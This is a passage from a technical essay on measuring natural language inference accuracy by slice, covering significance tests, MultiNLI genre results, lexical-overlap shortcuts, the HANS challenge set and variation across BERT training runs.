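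It also helps to work out beforehand how small a gap a slice could reveal. Suppose a model's overall accuracy is 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a slice where its true accuracy is 78%, an analyst needs about 100 pairs from that slice. If the true accuracy is 83%, the analyst needs about 360 pairs, and if it is 86%, about 2,200. A MultiNLI genre is therefore barely large enough to reveal a two-point weakness, while a slice of 30 pairs will miss many weaknesses of ten points or more.

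These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. But a model may get all three hypotheses for a confusing premise wrong, and the true margins are then wider than the calculated ones.

### Comparing two models on the same slice

Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when one is clearly better, because both answered the same pairs. Pairs that both got right or both got wrong don't help decide between them. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one model was right. If b is the number that only model A got right and c the number that only model B got right, the test statistic is

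(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In an invented example, model A scores 88% and model B 86% on a 2,000-pair genre, so A has 40 more correct answers. If only A was right on 70 pairs and only B on 30, the test statistic is 15.2, which is very strong evidence of a real difference. If those counts were 220 and 180, it would be 3.8, just short of significance. The accuracies are the same either way, so readers can't run the test if a paper publishes only accuracies.

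When the models differ on only a few pairs, an exact version of the test treats each of those pairs as a coin toss. In Ravuru and Srivastava's worst group, RoBERTa's gain of 5.7 points corresponds to five pairs. Even if the debiased model corrected five answers and introduced no new errors, the two-sided p-value for a single run would be 0.06. Whether BERT's ten-pair gain is significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction.

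Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, used McNemar's test to compare models on formal text and on versions with slang, emoji and filler words. With training on such text and a step to clean the input, the small encoder ELECTRA scored 82.19% on the original MultiNLI pairs, against 82.55% for GPT-4o-mini. The difference, about 35 pairs out of 9,815, was not statistically significant (p > 0.24).

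Comparing one model's accuracy on two slices requires an ordinary test of two proportions rather than McNemar's test, because the slices contain different sentence pairs. McNemar's test also doesn't directly test whether a new model has narrowed the gap between two slices. Finding a significant gap for model A but not for model B doesn't show that B is more even, because A's gap could be 4.1 points and B's 3.9, on either side of the significance threshold.

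The bootstrap is more flexible because it can give an interval for a slice accuracy, a difference between models or a difference between two gaps. The analyst draws premises at random with replacement until the sample has as many premises as the original, keeps all the pairs belonging to each one, and recalculates the quantity of interest. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole premises accounts for the relation between pairs that share one. When comparing two models, the analyst must score both on the same resample each time. The bootstrap is still unreliable for tiny slices. If a model got all eight pairs in a slice right, every resample also gives 100%, so the interval has no width even though eight pairs are too few to be certain.

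Published confidence intervals also need checking. Aluguvelly reports bootstrap 95% margins of ±0.3–0.5 points. The binomial formula gives about ±0.5–0.9 points for the study's accuracies and sample sizes. The reported margins are close to one standard error, so they may be about half as wide as they should be.

The same arithmetic qualifies a result from Sagawa and colleagues, who also tried sampling equally from all six groups so that the model saw rare groups more often. They say this failed on MultiNLI because it lowered both average and worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.2%, far more than the standard errors of 0.1 point. Worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, but each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points. Equal sampling clearly didn't help the worst group much, but it may not have harmed it. Group DRO's 11.3-point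 advantage over ordinary training in worst-group accuracy is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

### Looking at many slices

The weakest of several slices will look worse than average even if the model is equally good on all of them. If a model had a true accuracy of 67% on each of ten genres, with 2,000 test pairs per genre, its best and worst observed scores would still differ by about 3.2 points on average. At 88% accuracy, the expected difference would be 2.2 points. Anyone who picks out the best and worst genres and applies an ordinary significance test to them will therefore find significant gaps too often.

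Worst-slice accuracy has the same bias, which is severe when slices are small. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten slices with 87 pairs apiece. Its lowest observed score would average about 73%. Dividing the data into smaller slices would lower that figure, even with the same model. Two worst-slice scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same slices and the same pairs. Measuring the chosen slice again on held-out pairs removes the bias.

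If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 13 independent tests have a 49% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 26 have a 74% chance. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but it also makes real gaps easier to miss. Aluguvelly made 30 comparisons between versions of the fine-tuned models, so required p-values below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017.

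The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The procedure flags every slice up to the last one that passes. In an invented example with ten slices, the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.2. Five slices pass without correction, two pass with Bonferroni, and four pass with Benjamini–Hochberg.

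Bonferroni is the safer choice for a short list of slices when even one false claim would be a serious problem. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of candidates for further checking, which is how Ravuru and Srivastava use it. They test each surface pattern for an association with each label on one part of the training data, apply the correction, and retest the patterns that remain significant on a separate part. The analyst has to count every slice tried as a test, including those left out of the final table.

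### Several training runs

The intervals so far describe uncertainty about the test pairs for one fixed model. They don't cover the variation from retraining the model, which comes from random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the final layer. Runs with almost the same aggregate accuracy can differ on a slice, and they have differed widely on challenge sets built around lexical overlap. A weakness in one BERT run may therefore not be a property of BERT in general.

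Major failures are easy to spot. Some of Aluguvelly's RoBERTa-large runs on altered text collapsed to 33.82%, about the level of guessing, until the schedule raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. But a drop from 75% to 65% on a slice with 1% of the pairs would lower the aggregate by only 0.1 point, so the analyst has to compare the slice scores run by run.

Three runs are common, but they give only a rough idea of the variation. The 95% interval for their average is about ±2.5 times the standard deviation between runs, compared with ±0.7 times for ten runs. Extra runs also don't enlarge the test set. If the 87 pairs in a slice happen to be unusually hard, all three scores will be low. A table of slice results should give the number of pairs, the score of each run and the interval from sampling the pairs.

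### The tagged subset from 2017

Nangia and colleagues published one of the first breakdowns of MultiNLI accuracy by type of pair. They used 1,000 development pairs annotated with 13 tags, including negation, long sentences and high word overlap, and reported separate results for the matched and mismatched sets. Among tags frequent enough to interpret, they found none that marked a dramatically harder or easier subset. They concluded that no system seemed to exploit any particular narrow feature of the data, since the systems did reasonably well across the tags.

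The sample is too small to support that broader conclusion. The matched overlap tag covers 6% of pairs, or around 30 if half of the sample was matched. On those pairs, the BiLSTM baseline scored 50% and the three competing systems scored 63%. With 30 pairs, a score of 63% has a Wilson interval of 46–78%, so the results are compatible with no weakness or with a loss of more than 20 points. For the most common matched tag, modal verbs such as "can" and "might", the margin is still about ±7 points.

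The true number of pairs behind these scores may be smaller. A model would score 50% and 63% if it got four and five answers right out of eight, and five out of eight has an interval of 31–86%. But 15 and 19 out of 30 would round to the same scores, so the overlap scores alone aren't enough to determine the number of pairs.

Later papers used the same tags and reported scores precisely enough to work out the number of pairs. *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports matched overlap scores of 92.9% and 89.3%, which are 26 and 25 correct answers out of 28. No other count fits both these scores and the tag's 6% frequency in a sample of 500. But no score on 28 pairs rounds to 63%. Similar calculations reveal problems with other tags.

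| Matched tag | Pairs implied by Cheng and colleagues' scores | Scores in the 2017 table | Do the scores fit that many pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 28 | 50%, 63% | 63% doesn't; the nearest are 61% and 64% |
| Antonyms | 17 | 50%, 67% | Neither does |
| Quantity or time reasoning | 15 | 33%, 50% | 50% doesn't |
| Long sentence | 99 | 50%, 67%, 75% | 50% doesn't; the nearest are 49% and 51% |
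| Conditional | 23 | 100% for all four systems | Yes, but it is implausible |

The conditional scores are particularly odd. Cheng and colleagues' baseline was right on 77.8% of all matched pairs but only 69.6% of the conditional ones. The 2017 BiLSTM was right on about 67% of pairs overall but supposedly on every conditional pair. Most likely, the accuracies in the 2017 table come from a smaller or different set of pairs than the one counted in its frequency column, though nothing published there shows which pairs were used.

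In another error, the table gives two competing systems, TALP-UPC and Rivercorners, identical scores in all 26 rows. Their overall accuracies on the matched test set were 67.9% and 72.1%, so identical results on every tag are hard to believe. The duplication is in the published paper and is probably a copying mistake. It also weakens a secondary finding, that the three systems using attention within each sentence did relatively well on long sentences and negation, because only two of the three columns hold distinct results. On matched negation pairs, these systems beat the baseline by four points, or about five pairs if the slice had 129 pairs, as Cheng and colleagues' scores imply.

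These problems may also affect later comparisons. *Compare, Compress and Propagate* (2018) introduced a joint encoder called CAFE and reported that it scored 82% on matched overlap pairs, against 50% for ESIM. CAFE's score fits 23 correct answers out of 28. On antonyms, CAFE's 82% is possible with 17 pairs, but ESIM's 67% is not. The two models' scores may therefore come from different pairs, in which case the 32-point gap on overlap isn't a fair comparison.

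The overlap slice also hides a large difference between labels. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) divides the mismatched tagged pairs by gold label. Among the high-overlap pairs, InferSent, a sentence encoder, scored 95.2% on entailment (20 of 21), 41.7% on contradiction (5 of 12) and 0% on neutral (0 of 4). Its average over all 37 pairs is 68%, which looks unremarkable for a model of that period.

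According to the paper, such small counts make firm conclusions difficult, and the Wilson interval for the neutral pairs is 0–49%. But the intervals for entailment (77–99%) and contradiction (19–68%) don't overlap, so that difference is unlikely to be chance. It is consistent with a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment. The 2017 analysis found no sign of reliance on this kind of narrow feature. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) found the same tendency on a larger scale in three of the competition's systems, which mostly chose entailment when they misclassified contradictions with high overlap.

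## Accuracy by genre

Each genre has 2,000 test pairs, far more than the tagged groups from 2017. Williams and colleagues, who had the hidden test labels, published accuracies for CBOW and ESIM on all ten genres. Nangia and colleagues then added results for a BiLSTM trained on MultiNLI and SNLI together.

| Genre | CBOW | ESIM | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 67.5% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| Government | 67.5% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
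| Slate | 60.6% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| Telephone | 63.7% | 72.2% | 67.7% |
| Travel | 64.6% | 73.7% | 66.8% |
| 9/11 | 63.2% | 71.9% | 68.5% |
| Face-to-face | 66.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Letters | 68.3% | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| OUP | 62.8% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Verbatim | 62.7% | 71.9% | 67.2% |

ESIM's accuracy ranges from 67.9% on Slate to 74.8% on government text. This 6.9-point gap is nearly five standard errors. If all ten genres were equally hard, chance would produce a range of about 3.1 points, less than half as large. CBOW has a wider range, from 60.6% on Slate to 68.3% on letters.

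Slate accounts for most of the variation in ESIM's accuracy across genres. ESIM's accuracies on the other nine genres span 3.6 points, close to the spread of about 3.0 expected from chance alone. CBOW's accuracies on those nine genres span 5.6 points, more than chance would explain.

### Is Slate really the hardest genre?

The genre ranking in the BiLSTM column conflicts with those for CBOW and ESIM. BiLSTM accuracy is second-highest on Slate and lowest on letters, but the other two models both do very well on letters. Either the ranking depends on the model or one of the tables is wrong.

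Later experiments suggest that the BiLSTM column is wrong. In *Progressive Memory Banks for Incremental Domain Adaptation*, Asghar, Mou and colleagues (2018) trained their own BiLSTM, which scored 68.4% on the official test set, close to the 2017 BiLSTM's score. They also trained and tested it on one genre at a time. They trained a second model, a recurrent network with an added store of learned vectors, on all five training genres at once. In *UDApter*, Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base on each genre separately.

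| Model | Training data | Fiction | Government | Slate | Telephone | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (Asghar and colleagues) | Same genre | 65.0 | 66.5 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| Memory network (Asghar and colleagues) | All five genres | 70.6 | 73.3 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
| BERT-base (Malik and colleagues) | Same genre | 78.6 | 82.2 | 74.1 | 78.4 | 81.8 |

The BERT figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and should be close to accuracy here because the labels are nearly balanced. Slate has the lowest score in every row. BERT scores 8.1 points lower on Slate than on government text. With about 1,940 test pairs per genre, that gap is about six standard errors.

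A BiLSTM therefore follows the pattern. Adding SNLI to the training data is also an unlikely explanation, since Williams and colleagues found that it changed overall MultiNLI accuracy very little.

The 2017 BiLSTM column has the correct average, 67.4%, but its scores are oddly even. The highest and lowest differ by only 2.1 points, less than the 3.2 expected by chance from ten equally hard genres. Shuffled genre labels among the test pairs could explain this, because every row would then be a random sample of the whole test set. Accidentally swapping two rows could not cause it, because Slate's low score would still appear somewhere in the column. This is a guess, but genre labels are inconsistent elsewhere in the paper. A table of similar sentences lists "my son loved learning about computers in high school" as telephone speech for two systems and as fiction for a third.

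Williams and colleagues attribute Slate's difficulty to its wide range of topics and linguistic phenomena. Annotators also agree least often on Slate, but they agree only slightly more often on government text, where ESIM and BERT score highest.

### Training on one genre and testing on another

A model can do badly on a genre because the text is hard or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Training on one genre at a time helps separate these causes.

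Williams and colleagues trained separate CBOW models on each of the five MultiNLI training genres and on SNLI captions. For each training genre, the best model was the one trained on that genre, and the SNLI model did worse on every genre than any model trained on MultiNLI text. The telephone model did best on face-to-face conversation, at 63%, almost a point higher than on telephone calls. Slate was difficult to classify, with an average accuracy of 57.5% across the models, but it was useful training data. The Slate model was the most accurate on 9/11 (55.6%) and Verbatim (57.2%), and did relatively well on travel and government text.

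These figures don't fully support the idea that Slate was unusually hard in this experiment. If the best model scored 55.6% on 9/11, the average there must have been lower than Slate's 57.5%. The same holds for Verbatim. With so little training data, unfamiliar genres may have been a bigger obstacle than Slate's variety.

Malik and colleagues provide a fuller comparison with BERT. Each row in the table below is a training genre, and each column is a test genre.

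| Trained on | Fiction | Government | Slate | Telephone | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 78.6 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Government | 72.7 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 76.3 |
| Slate | 75.3 | 80.8 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| Telephone | 74.5 | 79.2 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 75.3 |
| Travel | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 81.8 |

The same-genre scores on the diagonal come from updating all of BERT's weights. The other scores come from freezing BERT and training only small added layers, called adapters. Part of the difference between the two kinds of score may therefore come from the training method.

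Slate is again a good source of training data, which is rare for a genre that is also hard to test on. Among models trained on a different genre from the test genre, the Slate model ranks first on fiction and telephone and a close second on government and travel.

Test genre affects accuracy more than training genre does. Depending on which other genre a model was trained on, it scores 79–81 on government text and 70–72 on Slate.

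The table also distinguishes hard genres from unfamiliar ones. Telephone scores fall by an average of 6.9 points when telephone data is left out of training, and travel scores fall by 5.9 when travel data is left out. Slate scores are low even with Slate training data, and fall by only 2.9 without it. More Slate examples would probably raise Slate scores less than more telephone transcripts would raise telephone scores.

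Asghar and colleagues got a similar result with their memory network. Training only on fiction, rather than on the test genre, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on government text, 7.4 on travel and 5.8 on telephone, but only 3.5 on Slate. After they added government data, accuracy on Slate reached 61.0%, higher than the 59.3% from training on Slate alone.

*iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) presents a tool that searches for words and other features associated with high error rates. In the paper's example, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trains on government text and scores 80% on it but 72% on travel guides. BERT scores almost the same on the two genres when it has trained on each, so travel guides are not inherently harder. Most of the eight-point drop therefore probably comes from unfamiliar material.

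The word most strongly associated with errors was "island", which occurs in only 15 of the government training examples. Some of the mistakes seem to involve missing knowledge, such as that Milos is not in Africa. Others don't fit that explanation, such as the model's failure to connect a "financial center" with banks, although "financial" appears in more than 1,000 training examples. Yuan and colleagues present the case as a hypothetical user's session with the tool, and they infer these causes from reading examples rather than from retraining the model.

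### Why matched and mismatched scores were so close

These results show little sign that unfamiliar genres are harder. ESIM's scores on the matched set and the mismatched set, which contains the unfamiliar genres, differ by only 0.2 points. Of the eight systems in the 2017 shared task's results, including the baseline, five scored slightly higher on the mismatched set, two scored the same on both, and one scored a point lower. With 7,500 pairs from each set in the final scoring, a one-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors.

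Nangia and colleagues took this as a sign that the systems had learned fairly general representations of meaning. But the two sets contain different genres, so the comparison depends on how hard the genres are as well as how familiar they are. Slate lowers the matched average, and letters, an easy genre, raises the mismatched average. Without Slate, ESIM's matched average would be 73.4%, about a point above its mismatched average. The difference for CBOW is similar. A point is less than two standard errors here, and dropping the worst genre after seeing the scores favours the matched set, so this shows only that the overall averages could hide a modest loss of accuracy on unfamiliar genres.

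The unseen genres also partly resemble the training data. Face-to-face conversation is similar to telephone conversation, and training on Slate prepares a model fairly well for several kinds of non-fiction. The same group of crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, so the hypotheses in mismatched pairs come from the same source as those in the training set. A model trained on all five genres has about five times as much data as a single-genre model, and the data is more varied.

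A fair measure of how much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar genre compares results on the same test genre with and without training data from that genre. In the BERT experiment, the loss averages 4.6 points, including any effect of the different training methods. The loss would probably be smaller if the model could still learn from the other four genres, but comparing the two averages doesn't show by how much.

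### Does the model need to know the genre?

Nangia and colleagues also checked whether the sentence vectors carried information about genre. For each of 1,000 random sentences from the matched test set, they found the sentence with the most similar vector among all the premises and hypotheses in the set. The two sentences shared a genre between 54.7% and 74.0% of the time, depending on the system. With five equal genres, random matching would give about 20%.

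The test exaggerates how much the vectors group sentences by genre, because a premise and its hypotheses always come from the same genre. For a Slate hypothesis about critics who loved a Merchant-Ivory film, all five systems picked its own premise. For a travel sentence about students who love their school's history, four of the five picked a sentence from telephone or Slate that was also about loving something or about school. Excluding sentences with the same premise would give a better test. Even then, a match in genre might reflect topic rather than style, since two sentences about films are both likely to come from Slate.

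*Dynamic Meta-Embeddings for Improved Sentence Representations* (2018) describes a model that learns how much weight to give to word vectors from different sources. The model relied heavily on vectors from novels for the fiction genre and on vectors from Wikipedia for travel. For telephone calls, it gave more weight to vectors from novels than to those from film subtitles, which was less expected. These weights don't show that the choice of vectors improved accuracy on any particular genre.

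Including the genre in a model's input might help if genre affects how a sentence pair should be interpreted. Htet and Dras (2025) tested this in *Myanmar XNLI*, which extends XNLI, a multilingual test set built from the same ten genres, to Myanmar (Burmese). They put a special genre token before both sentences and fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual version of DeBERTa. Some test genres have no training data, so they assigned each of these to a similar training genre, for example face-to-face to telephone and letters to Slate.

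Accuracy on Myanmar rose from 79.46% to 79.76%. The token corrected 147 answers but introduced 132 errors, a difference that is far from significant (McNemar statistic 0.7). Htet and Dras describe the improvement as small but consistent across languages, which holds only when the training and test languages are the same. In that case, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points in all four languages. Across all 16 combinations of training and test language, it rose in 11 and fell in 5.

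The effect is probably small because the sentences already contain most of the information in the label. The study doesn't report accuracy by genre, so accuracy may have risen usefully on one genre and fallen on another.

### Informal language

Telephone calls and fundraising letters differ in topic as well as style, so MultiNLI's genre scores can't show whether informal language itself causes errors. Two recent studies are relevant, one using naturally occurring genres and the other using altered text.

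In *ESNLIR*, Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique (2025) collected Spanish sentence pairs from eight genres. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on more than seven million pairs. Its accuracy was highest on clinical cases (73.5%) and lowest on TED talks (59.7%), although neither genre was in the training data. Legal documents were second highest, at 72.7%, and web comments second lowest, at 64.7%. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that informal writing follows looser rules, which makes its patterns harder to learn.

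The accuracy gap between clinical cases and talks is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 196 clinical and 548 talk pairs, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 21 points. Accuracy also differs widely between sources within a genre. Interviews by Colombia's truth commission, which are classed as legal text in the corpus, scored 51.5%, below even the talks.

The labels are a bigger concern because they were assigned automatically. Software extracted the pairs from existing text by finding sentences that began with a linking phrase, pairing each with the sentence before it and taking the label from the phrase. "Sin embargo" (however) marked contrast and "por lo tanto" (therefore) marked reasoning, a fourth label alongside contrast, entailment and neutral. When students labelled 2,000 pairs, their majority choice matched the automatic label on only 974. On those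 974 pairs, accuracy rose to 71.9% on comments and fell to 66.7% on legal text, putting comments ahead. Talks still had the lowest accuracy and clinical cases the highest, but these genres had only 34 and 51 pairs, respectively. The results are weak evidence that informal writing makes inference harder, because linking phrases may be less reliable as labels in informal text.

Aluguvelly isolates style better by changing the wording of existing pairs while keeping the gold labels. One version replaces words with slang, such as "going to" with "gonna". Another replaces words with emoji, a third adds a filler expression such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the hypothesis, and a fourth combines all three changes. These are the accuracies on MultiNLI, without any special training or cleaning of the text:

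| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 81.5% |

Slang has little effect on accuracy, but one meaningless filler expression lowers ELECTRA's accuracy by six points. Emoji have little effect on MultiNLI, but on SNLI they lower the accuracy of both fine-tuned models by about eight points.

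The two kinds of failure have different causes. ELECTRA's tokeniser has no entries for the emoji, so it replaces them with a general "unknown" token before the network processes the sentence. This happened in 93.6% of the altered SNLI pairs, with an average of almost three lost words per pair. RoBERTa's tokeniser can represent any character, but it splits emoji into several pieces that seem to carry little meaning for the model.

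Filler expressions reach the network intact. The model appears to treat them as content because the NLI training data contained none, and it wrongly labels more pairs as contradictions. Including altered examples in training restored ELECTRA's accuracy on the filler version to 81.6%, while removing the fillers before testing raised it only to 77.1%. The second result is puzzling because the filter supposedly removed every filler, which should have brought accuracy back to the original 81.5%.

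Aluguvelly describes the training data as entirely formal and edited, but about a fifth of MultiNLI's training pairs have premises from telephone calls. The narrower explanation, that the training data lacked these particular expressions, fits the results better. If so, a weak score on an informal genre may come from a few unfamiliar tokens rather than from informality in general. Real informal text also has interruptions, unfinished sentences and missing context, which the experiment didn't test.

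### Current language models

No per-genre MultiNLI results appear to have been published for the large language models in use in 2026. The GPT-4o-mini scores above combine all the matched genres. The closest recent work is *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?* (2024), which treats the five training genres as separate domains and studies how to adapt generative models from one to another.

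It is therefore unknown whether Slate is still the weakest genre. Researchers could find out with little effort from existing predictions, because every development pair has a public genre label. For a model with 88% accuracy, the full matched set would give a margin of about ±1.4 points per genre. A random sample of 2,000 pairs, the size that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used for commercially hosted models, would widen the margin to about ±3.2 points. That sample would be large enough to detect a gap the size of BERT's eight points between Slate and government text, but not a gap of two or three points.

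## Accuracy by lexical overlap

Overlap needs more careful slicing than genre because it correlates with the gold label. Pairs with many shared words are disproportionately entailments, since crowdworkers who need a sentence that must be true can save effort by reusing the premise's words. Each MultiNLI genre, by contrast, has roughly equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, because every premise has one hypothesis of each kind.

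*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise (100% containment). Of the 392,702 training pairs, 2,419 meet this condition; 2,158 of these are entailments and 261 are not.

A program that always answers "entailment" would therefore score 89.2% on this high-overlap slice, which is higher than BERT-large's 86.3% on MultiNLI as a whole. Dividing the slice by gold label shows that the program scores 100% on the entailments and 0% on the other pairs, a failure that the slice score alone would hide.

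The 261 exceptions that expose this shortcut make up less than 0.07% of the training set. If the matched development set has the same proportions, it contains about 60 pairs with full containment, and only six or seven of those are not entailments. A model could get all of these non-entailments wrong and lose less than 0.1 point of aggregate accuracy.

Many of the exceptions also do little to discourage the shortcut during training. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis leaves out, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. The remaining 128 exceptions make up about three in 10,000 training pairs. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

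### The HANS challenge set

Natural data has so few exceptions that McCoy and colleagues generated their own. Their challenge set, Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems (HANS), has 30,000 pairs with full containment, half of which are entailments. It tests three heuristics, or shortcut rules, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Example where it works | Example where it fails |
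|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence built from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
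| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." → "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

Each heuristic has ten templates and gives the right answer for five of them and the wrong answer for the other five. A program fills each template with different words to produce 1,000 pairs. One subsequence template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. One resulting pair is "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran."

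The three groups don't share examples. In the lexical overlap group, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise. In the subsequence group, it is never a complete phrase or clause of the premise.

McCoy and colleagues also controlled the vocabulary. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, which rules out hypotheses such as "The book read the student" that a model could reject without using the premise. For templates that depend on how a particular verb works, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction the template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer." It would be unfair to test a model on that pair if its training data only contained "believed" with a noun as its object.

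HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the choice between neutral and contradiction is often unclear. For example, if a judge helped an actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which supports neutral, but the sentence suggests otherwise, which supports contradiction. Models still predict one of the three MultiNLI labels, and both neutral and contradiction count as non-entailment.

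### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Decomposable Attention (DA) aligns the words of the two sentences but ignores their order. ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN combines them phrase by phrase, following a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The fourth model was BERT. In the table, "E" marks pairs that are entailments, where the heuristic is right, and "N" marks pairs that are not.

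| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, E | Subsequence, E | Constituent, E | Overlap, N | Subsequence, N | Constituent, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Every model scored at least 93% on each group of entailments. On the non-entailments, nine of the twelve scores were below 10%, although random guessing between two labels would give 50%.

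A single HANS score would hide this pattern. BERT answered "entailment" for about 93% of the pairs, but its average accuracy across the six groups is about 55%, which looks slightly better than guessing.

BERT's accuracy also varied within the groups. It scored 39% on sentences with "and", such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% on simple subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge". Neither clause follows from sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". BERT labelled this correctly about half the time for the first clause ("The doctor resigned") but never for the second ("The lawyer danced").

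BERT may be able to tell a subject from an object despite these failures. Earlier research had found that it does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MultiNLI probably gave BERT too weak a signal to use this ability for inference. They also argued that the training data contains some evidence against the heuristics, because SPINN scored higher than ESIM and DA on the subsequence and constituent groups. SPINN's best score was 11%, so that evidence must be weak or hard to learn from.

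People find HANS harder than MultiNLI too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% for the same population on MultiNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers scored 75% on entailments and 77% on the other pairs, so their mistakes don't suggest that they relied on shared words. The crowdworker average includes the 95 participants who got every control question right and excludes the 105 who did not.

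### One hundred runs of the same model

Those BERT scores come from one training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training pairs.

| Test pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
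| HANS non-entailments, overlap group | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| – sentences with "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS non-entailments, subsequence group | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS non-entailments, constituent group | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The runs are almost indistinguishable on MultiNLI but differ by up to 50 points on the overlap group. On MultiNLI development pairs, two runs chose the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. Choosing the run with the best MultiNLI score would therefore be a poor way to find one that handles word order.

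The original finding of 0% on subject-object swaps was partly due to chance, since the average run scored 19% and the best scored 66%. The broader finding still holds, because even the best run was only slightly better than guessing on the overlap group, and every run failed on passive pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers."

This variation also affects comparisons between models. The standard deviation on the overlap group is 12 points, so two runs of the same model would typically differ by 13 or 14 points. If a researcher runs an old and a new method once each and the new one scores 15 points higher, the difference could easily be due to chance.

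McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many settings of BERT's weights fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the 100 runs fall into separate "basins", regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. Grouping the runs by basin gives almost the same result as grouping them by whether they do well or badly on HANS's overlap pairs.

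### Adding a few targeted training pairs

If the training data is the problem, adding suitable examples should help. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen first enlarged MultiNLI's training set by about 8%, adding 30,000 new pairs generated from the same templates as HANS. BERT then scored 100% on every HANS group, and its MultiNLI accuracy didn't fall.

BERT could simply have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT scored 97% on the non-entailments with prepositional phrases, which it had not seen in training. But when they left out passives that are entailments, its score on those fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still included passives that are not entailments, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to answer "non-entailment" for any passive.

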